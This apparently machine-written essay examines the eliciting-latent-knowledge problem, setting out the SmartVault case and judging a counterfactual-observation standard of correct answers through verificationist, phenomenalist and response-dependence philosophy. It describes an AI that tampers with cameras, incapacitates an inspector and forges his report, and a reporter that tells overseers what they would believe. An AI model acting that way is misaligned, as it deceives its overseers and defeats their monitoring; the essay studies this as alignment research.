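# Defining what questions about AI-monitored situations mean by what people would observe

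## The vault, the diamond and what a standard of correct answers is for

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check. The standard example comes from the first report of the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies how to keep powerful machine-learning systems doing what people want. The report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes an AI that guards a diamond and an owner who sees the diamond only through a camera. If someone may have tampered with the camera, the owner cannot tell from the picture whether the diamond is there and has to ask the AI.

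One proposal, the counterfactual observation standard, is that the AI's answer is correct if suitable observers would reach it under better conditions of observation than the actual ones, for example with more sensors, more time or a direct look. The standard is counterfactual because it concerns what people would conclude from a better look, which in most cases nobody gets.

### A vault that plans by predicted video

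Christiano and colleagues describe the SmartVault, a building with many sensors and actuators that can work together in complicated ways to stop a robbery. The owner cannot operate the actuators well enough, so an AI does. The AI's central part is the predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. The AI then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted footage scores well.

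The search optimises how the video looks, and nothing in this loop refers to the diamond itself. A video of a diamond on a pedestal can come from a real diamond or from a convincing picture of one. Some action sequences stop the burglar, while others replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera so that its image no longer depends on what is in the room (sensor tampering). Once a plan is too complicated for a person to follow, the owner cannot tell from reading it which of these it will do.

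This can happen without a burglar outwitting the AI. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the problem, describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The AI might be able to stop him easily, but if people reward footage that shows a diamond, training pushes the AI towards letting him finish.

The obvious remedy is to add more sensors, such as cameras that watch each other or a person who walks in and checks. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't rely on it, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every sensor at once. They also dislike the prospect of owners endlessly adding cameras to protect a diamond from their own security system. They count the person who walks in as another sensor, since in the worst case the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection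 report itself. This matters for anyone who hopes to define truth by "a direct look", because looking is also a physical process that produces a reading, and something can interfere with that process.

### Two reporters that agree until it matters

The alternative is to get the answer from the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts, other than by luck, what a doctored camera will show after the diamond has gone, its computation must somewhere reflect the doctoring. So Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, which learns to answer human questions from the predictor's internal state. People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they are confident of the answers, and hope that what it learns carries over to harder ones.

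At least two reporters would pass that training. A direct translator translates what the predictor represents about the world into human concepts. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe on seeing the predicted evidence. Let $v_0$ be the footage so far, $a$ the actions, $z$ the predictor's internal state and $v_1$ the predicted footage, which the predictor computes from $z$. For the question "Is the diamond in the vault?", the direct translator outputs $T(z)$, where $T$ is some translation. The human simulator discards everything in $z$ except the footage and outputs $H(v_0, a, v_1)$, where $H$ is the inference a person would make.

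Suppose first that the theft is obvious. The camera shows a man smash the case and leave with the diamond, and the footage ends on an empty pedestal. The direct translator answers "no", because $z$ represents the man leaving with the diamond. The human simulator also answers "no", because a person who saw the empty pedestal would say the diamond was gone.

Suppose the thief tapes his photograph over the lens before he takes the diamond. The predicted footage shows a diamond throughout. The state $z$ still includes the photograph, since the footage could not be predicted correctly without it, and it still includes the diamond being carried out of the door. The direct translator answers "no", while the human simulator answers "yes". The owner has no reason to object to the "yes", because the footage seems to show a diamond.

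On a training set of only obvious cases, the two give the same answers and so get the same score. If the labelers are ever fooled, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistake.

### Coordinates and rooms

The translation $T$ is needed because the predictor and the owner may use different concepts to describe the world. Ontology mismatch is a difference between the concepts an AI uses to model the world and those people use to ask about it. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the owner thinks of the diamond as having a location with a few possible values: inside the SmartVault, inside a robber's pack, or out of the country. The predictor instead stores what is at each position $(x, y, z)$ in space (here $z$ is just a coordinate) and has no variable for the diamond's location. The translation is a short routine that goes through the positions, finds the diamond,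 and reports which of the owner's options covers its position.

This mismatch is about as easy to handle as a mismatch can be, because "diamond" is still one of the things the predictor can place at a position. If the predictor stored only atoms, someone would have to say which arrangements of carbon count as the owner's diamond, a question the owner has probably never faced. If it stored only the values of physical fields, someone would first have to say what counts as an atom. Christiano and colleagues find such examples useful for thinking but do not expect mismatches to take quite that form. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which a trained model predicts very well using internal structure that people would not recognise as concepts at all. They announced the work in the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, where they named the mapping between an AI's model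 of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

### From "should believe" to "would believe"

Christiano and colleagues distinguish the reporters by how they fill in the owner's concepts. The direct translator uses what the owner *should* believe, while the human simulator uses what the owner *would* believe after seeing the video and the actions. It is fairly easy to define what the owner would believe, since we can show somebody the video and ask. Defining what the owner should believe is harder, because to call the human simulator's "yes" wrong, we must say what makes "no" right.

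The story of the photograph doesn't need a separate standard of correct answers, because its narrator stipulates where the diamond is. The owner of a vault has no narrator, and neither does a researcher who faces an unfamiliar predictor and wants to write down $T$. Many functions of $z$ output "yes" or "no", and many of them agree on all the easy cases, so the researcher needs some way to say which of them are about the diamond. A standard of correct answers is meant to take the narrator's place by fixing, for each situation and question, the answer against which to mark a reporter.

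One candidate standard, correct prediction of observations, is too weak to be useful. *ELK Thought Dump*, a 2022 forum essay, describes it as the obvious definition of truth for a learner known only as a black box. By that standard, a predictor that correctly forecasts an hour of footage of a photograph has got everything right, and there is nothing left for the owner to be wrong about.

The counterfactual observation standard is attractive because it replaces the troublesome question of what a person should answer with a second question about what they would answer. The correct answer is $H(v_0, a, v_1, w)$, the answer the person would give if they also had evidence $w$, the readings of sensors that nobody in fact installed. This needs no theory of truth and no inspection of the predictor's concepts. The person answers in their own words, so ontology mismatch doesn't seem to arise.

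But the formula for the correct answer now differs from the formula for the human simulator only in $w$, so $w$ alone has to distinguish a right answer from a convincing one. The proposal is therefore only as good as its account of which extra sensors there are, where they are placed, who reads them, and what they would have shown in a building whose AI might have found them too.

### What the 2021 report asks for, and what it leaves undefined

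Christiano and colleagues do not adopt this standard or any other general one. They limit themselves to what they call narrow questions, which already mean something to the person and whose right answer would be "unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world". The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a contest that offered $5,000 to $50,000 for new training strategies, has the same restriction. The model has to answer honestly only "straightforward" questions, which have an unambiguous answer that the model knows.

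To show that a strategy fails, a critic must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong about something concrete, and that it knows the answer is wrong. For the first claim, it is enough that the model can predict how people would answer nearly any hypothetical question about the terms. The third would most likely rest on the model correctly predicting the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. A clear case is a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off. Christiano and colleagues set aside unclear cases such as a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with fresh carbon over many years.

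This restriction is a different test from the observation standard, although both are conditional (here, the answer *would* be unambiguous to someone who understood). Someone who understands the situation has, by definition, got the facts about the diamond right, while someone with ten more cameras may just have ten more fake videos. The appeal to understanding therefore cannot give a wrong verdict, but nobody can apply it without already knowing which observers have understood. The appeal to observation gives people a procedure they can follow, but the result can mislead them.

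In a footnote about the translation, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have "no precise way to specify what these functions should do", and no precise account of why such functions should exist. They offer a picture instead. The predictor's model and the person's model both predict well, so each presumably corresponds to reality in some way, and direct translation goes from the predictor's model to reality and from reality to the person's model. That seems to me the right picture to start from, but it doesn't define the step to reality or the step from it.

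Christiano and colleagues do work out one case in full, Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. Their imagined observers see only the number of live cells in each thousand-by-thousand block, and talk about objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. The predictor represents every cell. To find the probability that such an object is at a given place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the cell histories in which the matching pattern is there. The human simulator reduces each history to block counts and computes what the observers would infer from them. Everyone can see what the direct translator should output here because Christiano and colleagues supply the table that matches objects to patterns, but nobody has such a table for the vault.

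They can reasonably reply that their research does not depend on it. They are looking for training strategies that never fail unambiguously, and every strategy they have tried does fail unambiguously, so the fine points of definition can wait. This seems right as a way of testing training methods, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what makes an answer correct.

Later formal work has not filled this gap. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define the problem with causal diagrams and count an answer about a variable as true if it gives that variable's value. They assume that the AI and its developers share one set of variables and that every question refers to one of them. They acknowledge that this leaves out ontology mismatch, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's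 own model.

Their paper does make a distinction that any standard needs. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if the speaker believes it to be true, or at least most likely. If linesmen are right 99% of the time and a football referee passes on one of their mistakes, the referee has been honest but not truthful.

The observation standard judges answers by whether they are true. If the thief has fooled the predictor as well as the owner, a perfect direct translator will honestly answer "yes", and the standard will mark it wrong. The answer is false, but the reporter isn't at fault, because it accurately reported what the predictor believed.

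### Meaning, evidence and training target

People may have any of three purposes when they appeal to what observers would conclude if they had a better look, and these purposes have quite different requirements.

They may be giving the *meaning* of the question. On this use, "the diamond is in the vault" means that suitable observers would conclude it is there under better conditions. This is the most demanding use. It is refuted by a single coherent case, however improbable, in which the diamond is there and the observers would conclude otherwise. The definition must also describe the better conditions without presupposing the answer, so it can't refer to "observers whom nothing has misled about the diamond".

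They may want *evidence* about the answer. The owner sends in an inspector, or asks what a second camera would probably show, and becomes more or less confident. For this purpose, the better look only has to match the truth usually, in the circumstances the owner is likely to face. Exceptions make the evidence weaker but don't refute its use.

Or they may want a *training target*. People would take the better look in some cases, label those cases with what they conclude, and reward the reporter for matching the labels. For this to work, people must actually be able to take the better look in many cases. The reporter must also learn the intended behavior from the labels. Even perfectly accurate labels don't guarantee that, because a human simulator that predicts what people would conclude from the better look may match the labels as well as a direct translator does.

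So an approach can fail in one of these uses and serve in another. "The diamond is in the vault" can't mean that a second camera shows it there, because the diamond could be there even if nobody had ever built a camera. The second camera may still be excellent evidence. An inquiry by ideal observers with unlimited time might work as a definition, but it can't label any training examples, because nobody can run it. A burglar who could forge every reading that any instrument would ever give would be a serious problem for that definition, but the second camera would still catch burglars who only tape a photograph in front of the first one.

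## Writing the definition as a statement about possible observations

Anyone who wants the counterfactual observation standard to give the meaning of a question has to write it out as a definition. That requires saying who looks, with what, for how long and in what circumstances. A first version might read:

> P was true of situation s at time t if and only if, were observers O to examine s with instruments I for duration T under conditions C, they would conclude that P was true at t.

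The part after "if and only if" is a counterfactual conditional, a statement of the form "if A were the case, B would be the case". The conditional of elementary logic doesn't work here, because it counts as true whenever its first half is false. On a night when nobody examined the vault, "if observers examined the vault, they found a diamond" would be true, and it would still be true with "an elephant" in place of "a diamond". The counterfactual conditional avoids this by describing a situation in which the observers do look. But there are many ways two inspectors could have ended up in the vault that night, and in some of them the burglar hears them and leaves. So the definition also needs a rule, R, that picks which of these hypothetical situations counts.

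That makes five parameters to fill. Let P be "the diamond is on the pedestal", let s be the SmartVault on a particular night, and let t be three in the morning.

| Parameter | What it fixes | One filling for the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| O | Who looks and judges | Two gemmologists with good eyesight, no stake in the answer, and the diamond's certificate |
| I | What they look with | A magnifying loupe, a scale and a probe that measures how well a stone conducts heat |
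| T | How long they have (here a duration, not the translation inside a reporter) | One hour |
| C | The circumstances | Lights on, case open, instruments in working order, nobody interfering |
| R | Which unreal situation counts | The vault exactly as it was at three, with the gemmologists added |

The definition gives the right result when the thief tapes a photograph over the lens. The gemmologists don't use the camera, so they would find an empty pedestal, and the correct answer is "no". The extra evidence $w$ is now whatever the loupe, the scale and the probe would show.

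Small changes to how the definition is filled in can change the answers. Moissanite, a synthetic gem, conducts heat so well that a simple thermal probe can misidentify it as diamond, so observers with only that probe might not detect a swap. If T were one minute, the gemmologists might reach no conclusion at all, and the definition would then make both "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "the diamond is not on the pedestal" false. One repair is to count "yes" as correct if the observers would conclude that P, "no" as correct if they would conclude that not-P, and neither as correct otherwise. Some questions about the vault will then have no correct answer merely because an hour was too short for the observers to reach a conclusion.

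### Meaning as a method of verification

Philosophers have tried similar definitions before. Verificationism is the view that a sentence's meaning is tied to how people would verify it. *Verifiability Principle*, an encyclopedia entry, traces the view's first explicit formulation to Friedrich Waismann in 1930. Moritz Schlick put it bluntly in *Meaning and verification*: "The meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification." He followed the example of Einstein, who explained what it means for two distant events to be simultaneous by describing an experiment that would establish it.

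Schlick's example of the far side of the moon, which nobody had seen when he wrote, is close to the definition above. He argued that a question about the far side has meaning because we can describe what a person there would see or touch, even if nobody could get there. For him, verification only has to be logically possible, meaning that its description obeys the rules of the language, so it may even require something to travel faster than light.

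But Schlick needs to know less about the observer behind the moon than the definition requires us to know about the gemmologists. He is explaining what gives a sentence meaning, so he only needs a description of what would count as finding mountains there. The definition has to give a sentence a truth value, which depends on what the observer would actually find. If the trip would break a law of nature, the description is no harder to give, but it is harder to work out what the observer would find, because someone must decide which laws to suspend and what else would change. The observation standard therefore has to specify R, which the verificationists could leave unspecified.

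Schlick also held that people stipulate rules of verification rather than discover them. This applies to the thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years. If the owner has no rule for whether the result is still the same diamond, then on Schlick's view no inspection can reveal the answer until the owner makes a rule.

A. J. Ayer used the doctrine mainly to separate sense from nonsense. EBSCO's *Language, Truth, and Logic by Alfred Jules Ayer* quotes his criterion, by which a person understands a factual sentence if they know which observations "would lead him, under certain conditions, to accept the proposition as being true". The phrase "under certain conditions" is the parameter C, which this wording does not specify.

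*Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004), a set of teaching notes, distinguishes two answers to the question of how closely observations must bear on a sentence. Strong verification requires some finite set of observation statements to entail the sentence or, in a variant, to entail its negation. This excludes too much. No finite set of observations entails that arsenic is poisonous, since the next dose might be harmless, and none entails that there are no red swans. "Every liquid has a boiling point" can be neither proved nor refuted this way, because nobody can check all liquids, or all temperatures for one of them. The owner's question has the same problem if the observation statements only report what cameras show. A thief could have forged every reading, so the readings don't entail that the diamond is there.

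Weak verification requires only that some observation be relevant to the question. The question of whether the diamond is in the vault passes, because a camera image is relevant to it. But the image would still be relevant if it showed only a photograph of the diamond, so relevance doesn't determine the correct answer. Strong verification would have provided the link between readings and truth that the observation standard needs, but Ayer had to abandon it.

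### Church's three sentences

Ayer also had trouble saying what relevance is. His first attempt counted a sentence as meaningful if, together with some other premises, it entails an observation statement that those premises don't entail alone. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that nothing restricts the other premises. "The Absolute is lazy", a stock example of nonsense, entails "this is red" when combined with the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red". That premise doesn't entail "this is red" alone, so Ayer's criterion counts "the Absolute is lazy" as meaningful.

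In the 1946 second edition of his book, Ayer restricted the premises and required a meaningful statement to be directly or indirectly verifiable. A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if together with some observation statements it entails another that they don't entail alone. It is *indirectly verifiable* if together with a wider set of premises it entails an observation statement that those premises don't entail alone. Each of these premises must be true by the meanings of its words, directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

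The logician Alonzo Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, a two-page review, showed that almost anything still gets through. Take three observation statements, none of which entails another. In the vault they might be $p$, "monitor one shows a diamond", and $q$ and $r$, the same for monitors two and three. Let $s$ be any sentence at all, such as "the Absolute is lazy", and build the compound

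$$X = (\neg p \wedge q) \vee (r \wedge \neg s).$$

The argument, as *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* sets it out, then goes like this:

1. Add $p$ to $X$. This rules out the left half, so the right half holds and $r$ follows. Since $p$ alone doesn't entail $r$, $X$ is directly verifiable and may serve as a premise.
2. Add $s$ to $X$. This rules out the right half, so $q$ follows. If $X$ alone doesn't entail $q$, then $s$ is indirectly verifiable.
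3. If $X$ alone does entail $q$, so must its right half, $r \wedge \neg s$. Then $\neg s$ together with $r$ entails $q$, which $r$ alone does not, so $\neg s$ is directly verifiable.

Either $s$ or its negation therefore passes, and a sentence can hardly be nonsense if its negation makes sense.

The observation standard is not meant to determine which sentences have meaning, so Church's argument doesn't refute it. But C can cause a similar problem, because it has the same role as Ayer's extra premises. Suppose C includes a lamp that lights if and only if the Absolute is lazy. Observers who knew this about the lamp would reach a verdict, and the definition would give a nonsensical question a correct answer. Nobody would write that C on purpose, but "a camera that shows a diamond if and only if a diamond is there" has exactly the same form, and it makes the definition give the right answer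 by putting that answer into the conditions.

Berlin also made a more general objection, summarised in the last heading of Berlin (1954), in *Aristotelian Society Synopses*, that verifiability depends on intelligibility and not the other way round. The gemmologists know to bring a loupe rather than a seismograph because they already understand what a diamond is. This objection is serious if the definition is meant to explain the word "diamond" to a machine that lacks the concept, but it matters less if people who have the concept only want a way to mark answers.

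### Objects as possibilities of experience

Phenomenalism is a larger claim than verificationism. It holds that statements about physical objects can be translated into statements about the experiences people have or would have. John Stuart Mill gave an early version in *The Psychological Theory of the Belief in an External World*. He sees a sheet of white paper on a table and goes into another room. He no longer has the sensations the paper gave him, but believes that he would have them again if he went back, and would have had them at any moment in between. He concludes that matter is "a Permanent Possibility of Sensation". On his view, believing that Calcutta exists means believing that if he were suddenly set down on the banks of its river, he would have the sensations that lead people to say Calcutta is there.

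Mill's possible sensations come in groups, so having one tells a person that the others are available. The look of a diamond, for example, goes with a certain hardness and weight. A photograph over a camera lens provides the look without the rest, so Mill could say that the look alone never amounted to a diamond. After a theft, his account would wrongly count the diamond as present only if the thief could fake the whole group of sensations.

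The American philosopher C. I. Lewis made the translation more exact. Klemick, in *Sellars's Core Critique of C. I. Lewis*, reads him as holding that a belief about an object is an infinite conjunction of conditional predictions about experience. For the diamond, one prediction might be that if the owner seems to see a monitor and seems to turn towards it, the owner will seem to see a diamond. Lewis called each such prediction a terminating judgment, and *Lewis, Clarence Irving (1883–1964)* reports that he thought only these could be conclusively verified. The predictions for a statement about a diamond never run out, so the statement can never be more than probable. Ayer defended a similar translation in *Language, Truth and Logic*.

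The word "seems" matters because a prediction about a real monitor would refer to one of the objects that the phenomenalist has promised to translate.

### Chisholm's objection and the covered lens

Roderick Chisholm, a former student of Lewis, attacked the claim that a statement about an object entails at least some conditional prediction about experience in *The Problem of Empiricism* (1948). Klemick notes that Wilfrid Sellars, the better-known critic, raised a similar objection six years later. Let P again be "the diamond is on the pedestal", and let L be "if the owner seems to look at the monitor, the owner will seem to see a diamond".

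1. Suppose that P entails L. Extra premises never undo an entailment, so P together with any further statement M also entails L.
2. Let M be "someone has covered the lens with black tape, and the monitor shows only what the camera receives". M is consistent with P, because tape on a lens does nothing to a diamond.
3. If P and M are both true, the owner can seem to look at the monitor and seem to see only black. So P and M together do not entail L.
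4. Therefore P doesn't entail L.

The natural repair is to add that the lens is clear, the lights are on, the cable is intact, and the owner is awake with normal eyesight. With enough such additions, L may well follow. But each addition is itself a statement about a physical object, including the owner's body, and the phenomenalist has promised to translate those statements too. "The lens is clear" might become "if the owner seems to inspect the lens, the owner will seem to see bare glass". This translation fails in the same way, since the owner might inspect the lens in the dark. The translator never reaches a conditional that is about experience alone and still follows from the statement about the diamond.

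Inferring objects from experience has a matching weakness. The New World Encyclopedia gives the example of white wallpaper that looks red under red light. A viewer can't tell from the wall's appearance whether the red is in the paper or in the lamp, much as the owner can't tell from the footage whether the camera faces a diamond or a photograph.

### Lewis's reply

Lewis replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948), that the link is probabilistic. The statement about the diamond entails only that the owner will probably seem to see one. Let $S$ be that the owner seems to look at the monitor, and $E$ that the owner seems to see a diamond. Lewis can hold that $\Pr(E \mid P, S)$ is high while conceding that $\Pr(E \mid P, S, M)$ is close to zero. These claims are consistent because a new premise can lower a probability, although it can't undo an entailment.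 Chisholm's argument relied on its first step, which doesn't apply to probabilities.

So the reply works against the argument as stated. Its difficulty is where the high probability comes from. Let $m_1, m_2, \dots$ be the possible states of the camera, the light and the owner's eyes. Then

$$\Pr(E \mid P, S) = \sum_i \Pr(E \mid P, S, m_i)\,\Pr(m_i \mid P, S).$$

The weights on the right are probabilities of physical states. Suppose that when a diamond is present, an uncovered camera shows it 99 times in 100 and a covered camera never does. On a quiet street where one lens in a hundred is covered, the probability that the monitor shows a diamond that is present is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. On a street where burglars cover six lenses in ten, it is 0.4 × 0.99, or about 40%. If "the diamond is on the pedestal" meant that the monitor would probably show it, the sentence would be true on the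 quiet street and false on the other, even though the diamond is on the pedestal on both.

News about burglars changes how strong an image is as evidence, but it doesn't seem to change what anybody means by "diamond". This is a problem for Lewis if he tries to fix the weights by the meaning of the word, independently of local crime. He could also point to the other predictions in his infinite conjunction, such as what the owner would feel on touching the stone, but the same sum applies to each of them, with weights for gloves, numb fingers and good imitations.

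The probabilistic link is right as an account of evidence, however. It explains why the owner should trust a camera more on one street than on another. It still needs care in the SmartVault, because the AI selects plans by their predicted footage, and the rate of tampering among high-scoring plans may be far above the rate of accidental camera failure.

### Groups of sentences, and what makes a conditional true

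W. V. Quine, another of Lewis's students, rejected a premise that Chisholm had not challenged. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) he argued that statements about the world are tested against observation in groups, never singly. If the monitor shows an empty pedestal, at least one of the statements "the diamond is there", "the lens is clear", "the cable carries the camera's signal" and "nobody has edited the recording" must be false. Logic alone doesn't determine which one to give up. An owner who is sure the diamond is there can blame the cable, and can keep blaming it by changing enough other beliefs. On this view, the sentence about the diamond has no list of experiences of its own, so sentences can't be translated into experiences one at a time.

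Ayer had noticed part of this. He thought that no observation could refute a general law without supporting statements, and he used this point against those who made refutation the test of meaning. Quine extended the point to ordinary statements about objects and concluded that the unit of meaning must be larger than a sentence.

In *Empirical Propositions and Hypothetical Statements* (1950), Berlin objects that conditionals about observations seem to need something categorical to make them true. "There is a diamond in the vault" is categorical because it describes how things are, whereas "If someone looked, they would see a diamond" describes what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. If a person who opened the vault at three would have seen a diamond, the obvious explanation is that a diamond was lying there and would have reflected light into their eyes. The phenomenalist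 cannot give that explanation, because on their account the diamond's lying there is only another set of conditionals.

Mill's own examples illustrate the problem. He writes that whether we are asleep or awake, the fire goes out and puts an end to a possibility of warmth. On his view, one group of possibilities has modified another with nobody present to have any sensation. But it is hard to see how a mere possibility could undergo a physical process such as burning. Mill can answer that science needs only the regularities, such as the fact that the grate has been cold every time he has come back after some hours. Some conditionals may also have no deeper explanation. For example, it may be a basic fact that a radium atom would probably decay if left for long enough. But when a diamond is in a vault, the diamond explains what people would observe if they looked inside.

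The definition is awkward for verificationists too. The synopsis of Berlin's earlier paper lists statements that are both singular and hypothetical among those that verifiability in principle still leaves without significance. "If the gemmologists had come at three last night, they would have found the diamond" is such a statement. Nobody went and nobody can go back, and an inspection tonight would test a different conditional. The definition would therefore explain a plain claim about a pedestal using one that nobody can check directly.

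### A standard that does not reduce objects to experiences

The definition of the diamond's presence mentions gemmologists, loupes and lamps, and it does not require translating them into experiences. Schlick took the same position, denying that his view made a physical body "a complex of sense-data", except as loose shorthand for the trivial point that verifying statements about bodies requires sense-data. An observation standard can be weaker than phenomenalism in this way and still count the human simulator's answer as wrong when someone has taped a photograph to the camera lens.

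This considerably weakens Chisholm's objection, since a definition that may mention cameras can require a clear lens. The remaining problem is how long the list of requirements has to be. The gemmologists' conditions don't rule out a mirror that makes a stone in the next room appear to sit on the pedestal, or a drug in the ventilation that makes inspectors see what they expect. Someone can add conditions that exclude both, but a more inventive thief can think of a third trick. A blanket clause such as "nothing misleads the observers" would cover every case, but it would presuppose the answer.

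The regress also returns if the standard has to cover every question. If the owner asks whether someone has covered the lens, the definition will need observers and conditions for that question too, including the state of whatever they use to inspect the lens. A standard for diamonds alone can stop the regress by taking facts about lenses for granted, but a standard for an AI that answers questions about the whole building can stop it only if people agree to accept some facts without a test.

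Two gemmologists can still reach a verdict about one stone if Quine is right, but their verdict depends on everything else they believe. If they have a certificate that belongs to another stone, they will examine the right diamond with perfect instruments and conclude that it is the wrong one. So O must include the observers' beliefs as well as their eyesight and honesty, and at least the beliefs that matter to the verdict must be true.

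Berlin's objection applies to R, the rule that picks the unreal situation. Above, R picked "the vault exactly as it was at three, with the gemmologists added". How the vault was at three includes whether the diamond was there, so the rule relies on the fact that the definition was meant to explain. This makes the definition circular as an account of meaning. Someone who only wants labels for training can accept this, because gemmologists who actually enter the vault see what is there, and nobody has to work out what they would have found. But if they never enter, anyone who wants to know what they would have found must first ask what was on the pedestal.

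## Saying what an untampered sensor is without assuming the answer

The gemmologists' definition requires instruments in working order and no interference, and both conditions need explaining. The obvious explanation is that a working diamond sensor shows a diamond if and only if there is one. People describe tampering in the same way. Christiano and colleagues write of cameras altered to show happy people regardless of what is really happening, and nobody can apply that description without finding out what is.

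Let P be "the diamond is on the pedestal" once more, and shorten the definition to a single sensor:

> P if and only if a working sensor would show a diamond if it faced the pedestal.

Now replace "working" with its meaning:

> P is true if and only if a sensor that shows a diamond exactly when P is true would show a diamond if it faced the pedestal.

Suppose a sensor facing the pedestal does not affect the diamond. A sensor counts as this kind only if it would show a diamond when P is true and would not show one when P is false. The right-hand side is therefore true exactly when P is, so the definition amounts to "P if and only if P". No case can refute it, and the owner learns nothing from it. We could define ghosts the same way, by saying that there is a ghost on the pedestal if and only if a working ghost sensor would show one.

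This definition is little help when a thief tapes a photograph over the lens and the human simulator answers "yes". To mark that answer wrong, the owner has to establish that the camera was not working, which by this definition means it showed a diamond when there was none. So the owner can apply the definition only if they already know there was no diamond, in which case they don't need it.

Letting the definition mention lenses and lamps weakened Chisholm's objection, but the definition is still circular in this way, because one of the physical facts it now relies on is the fact in question.

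### Wright's demand for a substantial clause

Philosophers have met this difficulty with colour. Many have thought that being red is tied to looking red, though only to suitable people in suitable conditions. Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts tied in this way to the responses of subjects. Crispin Wright developed a version in which the responses are judgements, in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), and related papers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out his account. Let C be a description of good conditions for judging colour, and S a person who judges. Wright's formula for red is

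$$C \rightarrow (x \text{ is red} \leftrightarrow S \text{ judges that } x \text{ is red}).$$

He calls this a provisional equation because it requires colour and judgement to match only where C holds. He puts C at the front because creating good conditions might itself change the colour. An equation of this form for the vault would set no standard for any night on which nobody inspected the pedestal under good conditions, and those are the nights for which the owner wanted one.

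Wright requires C to be substantial. If C says "whatever S needs in order to judge colours correctly", the equation is true, but its truth has nothing to do with colour. He finds the same fault in a clause to the effect that no obstacle of any kind prevents S from determining the colour. He also requires C to be independent of the matter at issue, so that it presupposes nothing about what colour x has. (Two further requirements bear on whether good judgements make a thing red or only detect that it is.)

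"A working sensor" meets neither requirement. It means a sensor that does whatever is needed to report correctly whether the diamond is there, and we can't tell whether a given sensor fits that description without knowing whether the diamond is there.

Wright does allow the word "red" on both sides of the equation. S must have the concept of red to judge that something is red, but S can have the concept without knowing the colour of any particular object. The gemmologists' definition can therefore say that they "would conclude that the diamond is on the pedestal" without fault. The damaging circularity is in the conditions, which include a fact about this diamond.

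### What makes colour the easier case

For colour, Wright can say what the conditions C are. The surface is in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in the light found outdoors and out of shadow at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer is attentive and lucid, has statistically normal eyesight, knows what the colour word means and has no doubt that all these conditions are met. Wright avoids the phrase "ideal conditions" because it would just mean conditions that lead to correct judgements of colour. He also ties the standard to the eyesight people actually have today, so grass would still be green if everyone went colour-blind tomorrow.

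Statistics are enough for colour because if almost everyone sees a surface as red in the good light of a summer noon, it is hard to say what they could be getting wrong. Nothing chooses summer noons in order to fool people, either.

The vault is different in both respects. Nearly everyone who looks at the monitor can be wrong, because what is on the pedestal is a separate fact from what the monitor shows. The AI also selects plans by their predicted footage. Suppose the owner defines normal conditions by features anyone can check, such as the brightness of the room, the grain of the image and the way shadows move through the day. Footage with those features will look good to people, so the search will find plans that produce them whether or not the diamond stays where it is, and an abnormal night will look normal under the owner's definition.

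Wright thinks that his account already fails for shape, and being a diamond is more like having a shape than having a colour. An observer may be able to judge an object's colour at a glance, but has to look from several sides to judge its shape, so C must also require that the shape stays the same in the meantime. That presupposes that the object has a definite shape before anyone has judged it. Wright suggests avoiding this problem by having several observers look from different sides at the same moment. The gemmologists can't do the same, because they have to weigh the stone before they test it with the probe, and requiring that nobody swaps it during the hour presupposes a fact about which stone was there at the start.

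Measurement is also a better test of shape than looks are. Measuring something with a ruler can show that it isn't square, however many careful glances suggested it was. Measurements and careful glances mostly agree, but we can only learn that from experience, not from the concept of a square. Gemmologists also had to learn from experience which tests identify diamonds, since moissanite, for example, can pass a thermal test for diamond.

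Wright's discussion of morals contains the nearest match to "an inspector whom nothing deceives". There, C would have to include that the judge is morally suitable, meaning that the judge accepts the right principles. Nobody can decide whether a judge meets that condition without taking a stand on the moral questions the judge was supposed to settle.

### Four attempts to specify an honest camera

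Meeting Wright's demand means describing good conditions without mentioning the diamond. The simplest way is to list the known attacks and call the camera untampered if nothing covers the lens, the room has no mirror, the recording is unedited and the cable isn't spliced. The list is substantial because an engineer can check each item without knowing where the diamond is. But a thief could satisfy every item and still steal the diamond by feeding the sensor chip a pattern of infrared light that it registers as a diamond. Adding infrared light to the list would leave room for other tricks, and adding "and no other interference" would bring back Wright's "whatever-it-takes" clause.

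Defining tampering as known attacks and anything sufficiently like them requires a measure of likeness, and the likeness that matters is that the reading no longer depends on the diamond. Unknown attacks may still resemble known ones closely enough for a person or a model to recognise them. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* identifies this as one of two hopes behind several suggestions from other researchers. For instance, covert tampering may exploit the same unfamiliar physics as tampering that people can see. The post offers counterexamples to each suggestion, but the hope may still be reasonable as a bet about which attacks will occur.

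Statistical normality served for colour, so the owner might count a camera as sound if it behaves like most cameras of its model, but this fails when most of them share a fault. Suppose nine in ten have a software fault that freezes the last frame when the network is slow. On a slow night, a normal camera could then still show the diamond after a thief had taken it, while the abnormal one in ten would correctly show the empty pedestal. Wright's method of tying the standard to actual people helps somewhat, because the owner can define "normal" by how cameras behaved before the AI took over the building. The AI then can't make tampering normal by making it common, but any fault that was already common still counts as normal.

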